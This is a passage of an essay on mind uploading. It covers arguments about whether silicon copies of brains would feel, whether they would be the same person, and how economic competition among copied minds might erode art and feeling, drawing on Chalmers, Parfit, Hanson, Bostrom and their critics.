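In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) accepted that Searle's outcome is conceivable but argued that it is very unlikely in the actual world. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers held that they depend on a system's functional organisation, meaning its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. A silicon system would be a brain's functional isomorph if it shared this organisation in enough detail to determine everything the brain was disposed to do.

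His argument has the following steps.

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could feel nothing at all.
2. There could then be a series of systems between the person and the isomorph, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips that do the same job. All of them would have the same organisation and behave in the same way.
3. Somewhere along the series experience must end, either suddenly or by fading.
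4. It does not end suddenly. If it did, swapping a single neuron for a chip could switch off a whole field of experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump of that kind.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. Conscious, rational beings whose minds are working properly are not wrong about their experience on that scale.
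7. So experience does not end along the series, and the silicon isomorph is conscious.

Chalmers imagines the system in the middle, which he calls Joe, at a basketball game. Joe exclaims over the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. A half-converted singer would likewise sob at her brother's grave and call her grief unbearable while feeling slightly low. Chalmers argued that this is implausible but did not claim to have proved it impossible.

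Searle's own story conflicts with step 5, because his patient correctly believes that the world is going dark but cannot say so. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could hold this belief. The remaining neurons work exactly as before, and the chips do exactly what the neurons they replaced did, so no process corresponds to the new thought or the panic. Searle would need beliefs that correspond to nothing happening in the brain. This is a good answer to Searle, but it does not rule out the case of Joe, who believes that all is well.

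The philosopher Ned Block rejects step 6. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Block thinks Joe's mind is not working properly because his introspection is misfiring. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he is organised just like a healthy person, but Block objects that this assumes the point in dispute. People can be this wrong about their own experience, as when patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind, sincerely insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Block's objection also applies to this answer, which again judges Joe's health only by his organisation.

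Sebastián and Martínez, whose 2024 paper Mogensen discusses, defend the sudden ending that step 4 rules out. They let *H* stand for the vividness of experience and *L* for a quantity that tracks the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. They then imagine that vividness changes over time according to the equation

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

Vividness is steady when the right-hand side equals zero, which happens at *H* = 0 and wherever *H*² = (1 ± √(1 + 4*L*))/2. The largest of these values is stable. As *L* falls from 0 to −1/4, stable vividness drops only from 1 to about 0.71. Just below −1/4, the square root has no real value, so *H* = 0 is the only steady state left and experience collapses. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore have a drastic effect. Mogensen is unconvinced because Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation.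 Vividness in their model also passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, so experience still fades, though perhaps quickly.

Mogensen himself objects to step 3, suggesting that midway through the series there may be no fact about whether the person is conscious. If a vivid experience just is a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, then as chips replace neurons the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold a speck at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, such as a dimmer one. He is therefore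 not a clear case of a conscious being with false beliefs about what he feels.

This answer requires two disputed assumptions. One is that consciousness has borderline cases. Chalmers and many others find this hard to believe, though the slow evolution of conscious animals from microbes gives it some support. The other is that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If that is false, engineers could replace all the visual neurons first, leaving Joe definitely conscious but blind without knowing it. Mogensen shows that someone who ties consciousness to biology can resist Chalmers's argument without contradiction, but not that silicon lacks feeling.

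One can also doubt step 2. Mogensen notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have raised the possibility that only neurons and similar cells could do a neuron's job in the required detail. Chalmers can reply that he claimed only that *if* an isomorph existed, it would be conscious. This defends his principle but does little for someone hoping to be uploaded, who needs an isomorph that engineers can build.

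### Whether the feelings would be the same

An upload might feel something other than grief that produces the same tears and songs. Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is meant to rule this out. Suppose that replacing a whole brain with silicon would turn experiences of red into experiences of blue. Replacing some tenth of it must then change the experience by a noticeable amount. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the colour the patient experiences while staring at an apple. Because the copy functions like the original, the patient would not notice, which Chalmers finds incredible.

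Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front were exactly the same after the switch. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to consider the fading argument better than the dancing one. The case that an upload would feel *something* is therefore stronger than the case that it would feel what the original felt.

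Experiments may not do much to settle whether an uploaded person can feel. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe Schneider's "chip test", in which patients receive chips in parts of the brain that support consciousness and researchers look for signs that they have lost some aspect of experience. If patients reported such losses, that would count against the chips. Reports of no loss would be harder to interpret, because a chip that exactly reproduces the outputs of the neurons it replaces guarantees the same reports, whatever the patient feels. Chalmers sees no point in performing his own switch experiment for this reason. He knows he would report a constant shade of red, though he thinks such a report would be hard to dispute. Someone who already distrusts the reports of a fully silicon person has little reason to trust those of a partly silicon one.

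Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop doubting once friends and relatives have had partial uploads and behave normally. He is probably right, but their confidence would not show that the uploaded people are conscious, because Searle's imagined patient also behaves normally while losing consciousness.

### Whether feeling needs a living body

These arguments all concern the brain, whereas the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio begins with the rest of the body in *Descartes' Error* (1994) and later books. He describes emotions as changes in heartbeat, hormones, gut and muscles that help an organism stay alive, and feelings as the brain's perception of those changes. His account adds some biological detail to Hayles's objection to Moravec, because an emulated brain with no body would have no such changes to perceive.

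Functionalists can give the reply already available to Moravec, that engineers could simulate the rest of the body too. Damasio's account does not obviously exclude machines either. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed building soft robots that have to keep their own condition within safe limits, as a route to something like feeling. Such a robot could suffer real damage, whereas a simulated heart could stop and be restarted from a saved file, so it is unclear whether regulation without real danger would be enough for feeling.

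The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that probably only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism and allows that life need not be carbon-based. He rejects computational functionalism, the claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Only the order of the steps matters in a digital computation, but brains may also depend on exact timing, continuous electromagnetic fields and chemicals that diffuse freely through tissue, which a digital computer can usually only approximate. Other biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular materials. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces a conversation with Seth, argues that because neurons interact with metabolism, a complete simulation of the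 brain would have to include metabolism too.

Even if engineers do include it, whether the simulation would feel anything is disputed. Chalmers observes that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, whereas a simulated computer is a computer. If feeling is like wetness, a perfect model of the singer's brain and body would contain a model of her grief but no actual grief. Chalmers thinks feeling is like computing in this respect. His main support is the fading-qualia argument, so the functionalist reply to Seth is only as strong as that argument.

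Seth's critics have also pressed him on what living things have that machines lack. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the view as part of a balanced science but thinks that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers could perhaps build them into a machine. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, shares Seth's sympathies but considers his reliance on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by making and correcting predictions, "probably a wrong turn". Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious. A patient whose brain was being gradually replaced would be such a hybrid during the process.

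In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel separates two claims that biological naturalists tend to mix. They may mean that computers will never match some important ability of conscious animals, or that computers could match every such ability and still feel nothing because of their fine-grained physical make-up. They would have to make the second claim about a working upload of the singer, since it does everything she did. Schwitzgebel replies that this claim leaves consciousness with no important psychological role. He adds that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved in many different materials, and that it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with our chemistry could feel. The alien argument counts against requiring carbon, but it is less effective against Seth because the aliens would also be alive. Schwitzgebel himself does not rule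 out either claim.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a more specific objection. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the degree that its parts influence one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. This degree, written Φ, stays very low in an ordinary digital computer no matter what program is running, because each transistor interacts directly with only a few others. An emulation of the singer on a conventional server would therefore feel next to nothing, though artificial neurons with the same physical connections as her own might feel a great deal. She could stay conscious while her neurons were gradually replaced, then lose nearly all consciousness when a technician moved her to a server.

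Chalmers replies by extending the series. In the extended version, a tiny person does the job of each neuron. These people gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of every component's state, until one person does all the work. The organisation and behaviour never change, so if experience faded along the way, someone would again be badly wrong about it. A processor that updates billions of simulated neurons in turn is like that last person. Defenders of the theory can answer that the organisation does change, because the causes that count are those at work in the hardware, not those described in the records. The two sides disagree about where a mind's causal structure has to be, and the upload's behaviour would not settle the disagreement.

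Belrose (2026), a former researcher on the inner workings of AI systems, rejects the idea that machines can feel in *AIs are not people*. Belrose argues that AIs are abstract software that people can copy, reset and repeat endlessly, while an organism organises itself and accumulates experiences it can never undo. Belrose also argues that material matters, since nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks, and that history matters, since a genuine banknote and a perfect counterfeit differ only in where they came from.

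A functionalist can agree that breadsticks make bad bridges, because breadsticks cannot bear the load and both steel and stone can. Belrose in fact says that the difference in material between computers and organisms reflects a difference in function. The argument from history is harder to apply to an upload, whose memories and habits come from a person who grew up in the ordinary way. Whether a mind can be paused or copied seems to depend more on the available technology than on what anyone feels. If doctors learned to freeze and revive a human brain, as supporters of cryonics hope, it would have been possible to pause the patient's brain all along, and nobody would infer that she had never felt anything. Belrose also fears that a society that believed machines could feel would come to replace humans with cheaper digital minds. That is a reason to fear the belief, but it doesn't affect whether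 the belief is true.

### The duplication problem

Even if an upload can feel, it may not be the person who was uploaded. Chalmers compares uploading with teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a traveller and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 38 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives and 31 percent favoured the view that the traveller dies. Respondents who held that a person continues through linked memories and other mental states chose survival over death by 67 percent to 22, while those who held that a person is a brain or a living organism chose death over survival by 70 percent to 12.

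Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts from nondestructive uploading, after which the singer wakes in her bed and the upload wakes in a computer. The singer's house and friends seem to belong to the woman in the bed. The natural explanation is that she is the singer and the upload is not. But if the upload is not the singer when she lives, it is hard to see how destroying her brain during the scan could make it her, since the upload itself is the same in both cases.

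Defenders of uploading can reply that a person survives as whichever later being continues her most closely. If a singer is uploaded while her original body lives on in bed, the woman in the bed is the closest continuer, and the upload is the singer only if that woman dies. This is convenient for defenders, but it makes the upload's identity depend on what happens to someone in another room. They could instead say that both are the singer, but then the two must be the same person, even though one may be weeping while the other sleeps.

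Chalmers thinks the best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a brain whose halves live on in separate bodies. Neither resulting person is identical to the original, since they are not identical to each other. Parfit argued that the original still has what matters in survival, because both people inherit her memories, intentions and character. He called this psychological relation R. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and several, and it can be stronger or weaker.

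Even in ordinary life, an old woman may have none of the memories or opinions she had at six. Parfit imagined a range of cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's memories with someone else's, and another in which they replace more and more of the person's cells. He thought that whether a patient in the middle of either range is "really" the same person is an empty question, because it need have no answer beyond the facts about which memories and cells remain.

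If Parfit is right, the singer can treat destructive uploading as about as good as survival, provided that the upload is conscious and inherits enough of her. But she must give up the conviction that "Will I wake up?" must have a definite answer, which few people find easy. Practical difficulties also remain, such as two beings both having a claim to the house if she has survived equally in each.

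### Gradual and sudden transfer

Chalmers argues for optimism by imagining that 1 percent of a person's brain is replaced with artificial parts each month. It is hard to believe that the person dies in the first month, or in any other, so the wholly artificial system after 100 months should still be the same person. The replacement could instead take hours, and the person could stay conscious throughout. Chalmers is reasonably confident that the person would survive. He would happily undergo gradual uploading but would hesitate before destructive uploading.

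Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to prefer gradual replacement to scan-and-copy. They assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce physically identical brains of artificial neurons. They then connect the two through an intermediate case, in which artificial neurons settle beside the biological ones, learn their behaviour, and all take over at once when someone throws a master switch.

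Scan-and-copy differs from this instant replacement mainly in distance. The new brain is across the room, whereas each artificial neuron is only tens of microns from the cell it replaces. Over billions of neurons, however, these small jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene ask why a person should survive a move of microns but not one of metres. Any cut-off would be arbitrary, and it makes little sense for identical brains to contain different proportions of the old person depending on where they are.

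Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be quite fast. Replacing every neuron in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 a second, and doing it in one day would mean a million a second. Again Wiley and Koene find no rate at which survival could plausibly turn into death, so either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. Wiley and Koene favour survival in both cases, and compare a person to a book that exists in many copies. But someone who is sure that scan-and-copy kills could conclude by the same reasoning that gradual replacement kills too, only less noticeably.

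Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, answers that speed matters for ordinary objects. A tree that loses its leaves and grows new ones is the same tree, but replacing all its cells in an instant would produce a new tree. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones. A new part becomes incorporated by working within the object for a while. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts and each new part takes three units of time to become incorporated. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are still new at any moment, and the incorporated parts cause 97 percent of what happens next. That share falls to 85 percent when five parts are replaced per unit, 70 percent when ten are, and zero when all are replaced at once.

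On Weber's account, gradual replacement keeps one brain and slowly changes its material, whereas instant replacement and scan-and-copy both destroy a brain and start another. If a person lasts only as long as the physical system that supports her mind, the singer could survive the gradual procedure but neither of the others.

Weber's argument depends on that condition. In the instant case, each artificial neuron has copied the behaviour of the cell next to it, so the old brain does shape the new one, though from outside. Someone who thinks any reliable causal link between earlier and later mental states is enough for survival will conclude that the person survives. Weber also has to accept either a precise speed at which replacement becomes fatal or a range of speeds at which survival is indeterminate. He replies that trees and cars present the same choice, and claims only that it is reasonable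 to prefer the gradual method. That seems right, because gradual replacement counts as survival on more theories than scan-and-copy does. A person unsure which theory is true therefore has a reason to choose it, though Wiley and Koene may be correct that the advantage is an illusion.

### Reconstruction from records

Neither procedure is available to the dead unless someone has preserved their brains. The remaining option is the most speculative of Chalmers's routes, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from records. Limited records might reveal more than one would expect, because all human brains have a similar design, which narrows the possibilities. If the AI rebuilt Einstein, a pessimist would say it had made a copy, while an optimist would say Einstein had woken from a long coma.

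The choice between these descriptions depends partly on the same theories as before. Anyone who counts a nondestructive upload as survival should also count an equally accurate reconstruction. Weber's requirement excludes it, since a rebuilt statue is a replica even if the sculptor uses all the original stone. Reconstruction is also harder to make accurate, because the AI has to infer the singer's memories, whereas a scan copies them without anyone having to know what they are. Her recordings and the village's stories would leave out so much that the AI might give her a childhood she never had. On Parfit's view, the result would preserve something of her, though perhaps not much.

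### Merging with an AI

Uploading is supposed to preserve a person's character, while merging is supposed to change it. Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 called the Center for Mind Design, where customers can buy the meditative states of a Zen master or the arithmetic of a savant. The most ambitious product, Merge, enhances all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years, so it combines merging with gradual replacement.

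Whether the customer survives depends on what she is. If she is her brain and body, Merge kills her by replacing them. If she is a soul, she needs a reason to think it will stay with the new hardware. If she consists of linked memories and traits, she may survive the change of material, but a large enough change in memory or personality could break the links even if every neuron stayed in place. If there is no self, as some Buddhists hold, then there is no self to lose, and she can decide on other grounds. Turner and Schneider also consider a theory that requires a person to be able to connect her experiences into a story of her own life. A device that composed the story for her might weaken her identity while improving her recall.

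Turner and Schneider reject the claim, often made by enthusiasts, that the mind is software and can therefore move between machines. They argue that a program is an abstract list of instructions, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and makes things happen. This is a fair objection to Wiley and Koene's comparison with a book, but a weaker one to Moravec's pattern identity, because a running process does exist in time.

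Chalmers is more hopeful about enhancement. He thinks it reasonable to say that the original person survives even a complete change of mental design, if each step is small and leaves reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. A child becomes an old woman in the same way. But after many small steps, the being at the end of Merge might have none of the singer's memories or concerns, and be connected to her only through a chain of predecessors. Parfit would say that little of what matters had survived.

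Turner and Schneider doubt that philosophers will settle which theory of personal identity is correct, and recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They also advise adding devices that work alongside healthy brain tissue rather than replacing the tissue. This protects the customer if she is her brain, but not fully if she is a web of memories and traits, because an implant that removes no tissue could still alter those drastically.

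### What a copy could carry

The singer and her village have different interests in these disputes. If an upload feels but is not her, destructive uploading kills her. The upload would still miss her brother, know what the laments were for, and sing them differently as the years passed. The culture and the emotional life would continue in that new person, much as they would in a gifted pupil, but with far less lost. The duplication problem therefore matters less to anyone who cares mainly about the songs and grief continuing than it does to the person on the operating table.

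If the upload feels nothing, it could still perform all two hundred songs at the right weddings and wakes, and vary them as she would have. That might keep the tradition going as long as there were villagers to hear the songs and children to learn them, because they would have the feelings themselves. If the whole population were such uploads, the laments would continue but nobody would feel sad.

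## Whether competition would strip feeling and art from copied minds, 1992–2016

Even if the upload feels what the singer felt and really is the singer, she needs processing time, memory, electricity and cooling, which she or someone else has to pay for. In the 1990s, Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson began to ask what uploads would do for a living, and whether those who stopped work to sing and mourn could keep up with those who did not.

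### Moravec's diving suit

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) was less hopeful about uploaded humans than he had been in *Mind Children*. He imagined most of the inhabited universe as a single computer network, where uploaded humans live beside artificial intelligences that grew out of programs for chess, engineering, business or art. All trade their work for memory and computing time. Those who produce too little to sustain themselves shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

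Uploads start with a handicap because they need a simulated body and surroundings. A human mind copes badly without them, and Moravec noted that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that a brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, and supposed that the body and surroundings might take a thousand times as much. A chess program needs only a compact mathematical description of the position, not a simulated board or an opponent's face. Moravec wrote that an upload among such programs would be like someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

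She could economise in stages. She might first replace her simulated body, and the parts of her mind that interpret raw sensation, with simpler programs that supply only the details she would notice. She would still see faces and smell the sea. Since she would still be less efficient than the AIs, she might then buy replacements from them for some of her innermost mental processes. Each purchase would make business sense, but Moravec concluded that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

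If the first stage leaves experience much as it was, she loses little by it. The serious loss comes at the second stage, which is possible only if engineers can replace part of a human mind with something better. Moravec assumed they could. He also thought a few uploads might earn a living from "human-flavored art", so some songs could last as long as people bought them.

### Hanson's contract lawyer

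Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumed that copying a human mind would be easier than writing one from scratch. Engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. He compared this to porting a program to a new computer line by line.

His main example is a contract lawyer who has already uploaded. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would begin without her possessions, job or spouse. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, and she may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own brain and body. She keeps agreeing to further copies while wages stay above the least she would accept. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers wages, until they reach her minimum. By then many of the lawyers who wanted more have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of her.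 This takes only a few people like her, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive uploads today would work for bare subsistence. But the copies would come from those few, and lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values". Over many rounds of copying, he expected success to go to the lineages that earned the most in the long run, which would give up "frills" that did not contribute enough to productivity. Children would be a poor investment by this standard, because a copied adult can start work at once, but Hanson thought the desire to have them might be the hardest value to change. Someone who saw the deletion of a copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party would do better than someone who saw it as a death.

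### Work and feeling in *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended the argument to a whole society of uploads, which he calls "ems", short for emulations. He told Gizmodo how competition would set their pay. In symbols, the wage *w* for a type of job falls to

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*,

where *h* is the cost of renting and running an em's hardware, *T* is the cost of training an em for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *c* is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. If a million copies share the training, even a very expensive education adds almost nothing to each wage. Most of what remains is *h*, which nobody has yet been able to measure for a human brain. Hanson expects nearly all wages to settle within about four times the hardware cost once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs.

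Most of those wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. Hanson compares them to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state, and thinks they might work twelve hours a day. "Spurs" would do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes in the morning and that end or retire by the evening.

*The Age of Em*'s *Introduction* describes these workers as happy or sad, proud or ashamed, with friends and lovers. Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, because brains are so complex and poorly understood that engineers could make only limited tweaks. But ems may have less inclination for art, sex or parenting. He expects the features that last longest to be those that support social life or that humans share with most other mammals, which would presumably include grief. Some customs might even revive, since Hanson foresees more religion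 and ritual, perhaps with more group singing.

But an employer could change what ems feel without redesigning their brains. Hanson suggests that people might go back to a version of a depressed or lovesick em saved before the trouble began, instead of curing it. If the singer's employer wanted a steady worker, it could restart the copy saved the week before her brother drowned, which would still be fully capable of grief but would have no memory of his death.

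In a critical review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the ems would be much less human than Hanson supposed. He asked why employers who could choose a tiny sample of humanity to copy wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson expects ems to be married, extraverted and agreeable, because such people are more productive. But that pattern comes from economies in which employers have to hire people who also have lives outside work. It may not hold where an employer can copy someone at her best and delete the copy hours later.

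### The assumptions behind low wages

The fall in wages requires copying to be cheap and exact, markets to be competitive and lightly regulated, and enough capable people to prefer existing on low pay to not existing. Without cheap copying, the lawyer could not fill her profession with copies of herself. If a government or guild could restrict the number of copies, wages could stay high. The survival of human feeling depends on the separate assumption that nobody knows how to redesign a mind.

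Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive when other forms of AI were less than halfway to human ability. If other AI were further along, there would be much less reason to hire ems. AI has since advanced far more quickly than brain emulation, so this assumption now looks wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claimed less expertise on how likely his scenario was than on what would follow from it. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he put the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. If AI comes first, uploads will enter a market closer to the one Moravec described, where their competitors never needed a simulated body.

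### Bostrom's leaner minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) dropped the assumption that minds would remain whole. He challenged the belief that because evolution produced consciousness and culture, it will keep producing things worth having. He argued that nobody has good grounds for confidence in either a good outcome or disaster.

In Bostrom's first scenario, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload can then rent arithmetic by the minute instead of knowing any, hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and hire an executive module to run her personal life. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to those who don't. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody feels anything. Bostrom objected to a world with no one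 left to enjoy the wealth, not to minds made of silicon.

He acknowledged that this might not happen, because modules might work well only in roughly human-sized sets that had developed together. It is also unclear why outsourcing would end consciousness rather than change it. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do this. But Chalmers's fading-qualia argument does not show that consciousness would survive outsourcing, because it concerns replacements that preserve a brain's organisation, and outsourcing changes that organisation.

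In Bostrom's second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers can feel, so the scenario doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. They spend their lives on repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure" and have no time for humour, love, games, music or dancing, which Bostrom thinks give life much of its meaning.

To explain why leisure might be temporary, Bostrom pointed out that people today do not try to have as many descendants as possible. If they did, many more men would donate sperm. Human biology and modern preferences both limit population growth, so the economy has grown faster than the population and average income has risen. Uploads, however, could copy themselves as fast as someone could supply computers. A government that guaranteed every upload an income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

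Art may have a use that this account overlooks. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal of health, since a sick bird could not grow such a fine one, and people may sing and joke partly to display qualities that others can't observe directly. Bostrom saw several reasons not to rely on this to preserve art. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. An auditor might inspect an upload's mind directly, as a lender now checks bank statements instead of judging a borrower's wealth by an expensive watch. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth at Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies. Hanson likewise expects ems to show off less than people do now, because they would be poorer and would know one another better.

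### Two villages over fifty periods

Even a modest taste for art could shrink a group's share of the population. Suppose the singer's village and a neighbouring village upload on the same day in equal numbers. The neighbours put all their growth into new copies, so their population doubles once per period. The singer's village devotes a tenth of its growth to weddings, wakes and songs, so its population doubles 0.9 times per period. After *t* periods, the ratio of neighbours to singers is 2 to the power of *t*/10. After 50 periods it is 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the singers are about 3 percent of the combined population.

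If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson's working assumption has it, this would take about four years. Caplan did not believe growth would be that fast, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's present growth rate. The economy has been doubling about every fifteen years, so at twice that rate the same shift would take 375 years.

The singers have lost nothing in absolute terms. Their population has doubled 45 times, so there is about 35 trillion times as much singing as on the first day. Bostrom distinguishes a shrinking share like this from extinction, but calls both disasters because the rest of the universe's resources could have supported better lives. Someone who mainly wants the laments to continue could reasonably be satisfied. The more immediate danger is that a 3 percent minority depends on the majority to respect its property.

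The table shows how the outcome after 50 periods changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Doublings per period, neighbours and singers | Neighbours per singer | Singers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 and 0.9 | 32 | 3% |
| Singing earns back half its cost | 1 and 0.95 | 5.7 | 15% |
| Singing earns back its full cost | 1 and 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Neighbours give the singers a twentieth of their growth | 0.95 and 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
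| All copying stops after 10 periods | 1 and 0.9, then none | 2 | 33% |
| Wages start below the singers' minimum | 1 and 0 | about 10¹⁵ | almost none |

Singing could survive competition if it rested tired workers, held teams together or attracted customers. But competition would favour the songs that did these things best, so a cheerful song for the start of a shift might survive more easily than a lament that left listeners unable to work the next morning.

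Protecting a small group takes only small transfers. Once the singers have fallen to 3 percent, the neighbours can hold them there by giving up about 0.3 percent of their own growth. Hanson also preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, though he wanted the money to go to people who would otherwise lose from the change, which is different from subsidising art.

A limit on copying keeps the ratio of singers to neighbours constant if each village has its own quota, but if the villages must bid for places under a common limit, the neighbours can still outbid the singers. *The Age of Em* adds that limits that vary between groups may favour whoever is best at evading them.

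An early end to growth would also help. Hanson guesses that the em era might last only a year or two, with about ten doublings, before something else replaces it. Even without that, growth would run into physical limits. By Moravec's estimates, the atoms of the solar system could store about 10³⁶ people with their surroundings, which a single upload would reach after about 120 doublings. But Hanson expects selection to continue after growth stops, because lineages would still compete for whatever existed.

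The last row comes closest to Hanson's own mechanism. His lawyer accepts a wage at which her rivals refuse to make any copies, rather than outgrowing them by a tenth each period. If the singer insists on enough pay to take time off for wakes, and employers can find someone equally good who doesn't, her population stops growing immediately. After ten periods it is outnumbered by 1,024 to 1, so even a short em era could be very selective.

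### Whether only global coordination would work

Bostrom considered whether people could prevent minds without leisure or feeling from arising, but thought this hopeless. Error-checking could stop accidental mutations, but people would still change as they learned and enhanced themselves, and some people alive now would gladly give up leisure to make more copies. He preferred to change which minds succeed, by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still feel and play.

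He doubted that the market would do this on its own. Powerful competitors might steal from the people he wanted to protect or get laws passed against them, and those people's descendants might lose the taste for play. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may want music to exist in the distant future, but each knows their own contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend the money on something else.

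A country that imposed the tax alone would grow more slowly than one that did not, so selection would act on states instead of individuals. If the two villages share their growth equally, both double 0.95 times per period, and a third village that pays no tax outnumbers each of them by 32 to 1 after 100 periods. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one highest decision-making power, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a shared moral code that enforced itself. He warned that it might also be a permanent global tyranny.

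The arithmetic supports Bostrom more for large subsidies than for small ones. A region that protected only a 3 percent minority would grow at nearly full speed, and after 120 doublings an untaxed rival that started at the same size would be only about 1.3 times as large. A modest refuge for art could therefore last a long time without world government if its rivals competed only by growing, but it would fail if they could conquer it. *Will humanity choose its future?* (Assadi, 2025) lists strong defensive advantage, along with world government and strong multilateral coordination, as a condition that could stop competitive pressure. Communities safe from invasion would be free to ignore what their neighbours found efficient.

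### Hanson's defence of copied lives

Hanson accepts that selection would shape the ems but denies that this would make their lives bad. In *The Age of Em*, they are poor but have no hunger, disease or physical pain. They live in beautiful virtual places, love their work, and remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. He points out that almost all humans before the industrial era also lived near subsistence. He concludes that "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," and asks readers to consider the ems' lives from the ems' own point of view before disowning them as descendants.

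Caplan replied that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child faced the same poverty as most animals in history. He also asked why the owners of ems wouldn't motivate them with pain. Hanson had argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't, worked hard for fear of execution. Hanson also argues that slavery would bring little profit when free ems work for almost nothing. This weakens the motive for owning ems, but it doesn't protect an em whose employer already controls the computer she runs on.

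The ems' own satisfaction is also hard to interpret, because if employers copy only people who will welcome the job, nearly every em will welcome it, whatever the job is like. That doesn't make them mistaken, since natural selection also gave ordinary humans their attachment to life. A contented em who works twelve hours a day and sings with her team may well have a recognisably human life that is worth living.

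But she would probably be a copy of someone else. Hanson's defence concerns the people who would exist, and most of them would descend from about a thousand originals, who could bring only the languages, songs and customs they knew. Trillions of people could still have emotional lives after most of the world's cultures had died out. Unless one of the thousand had grown up in the singer's village, none of these people would know her laments, except perhaps from a recording.

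## The barrier between changed and unchanged humans, 1997–2018

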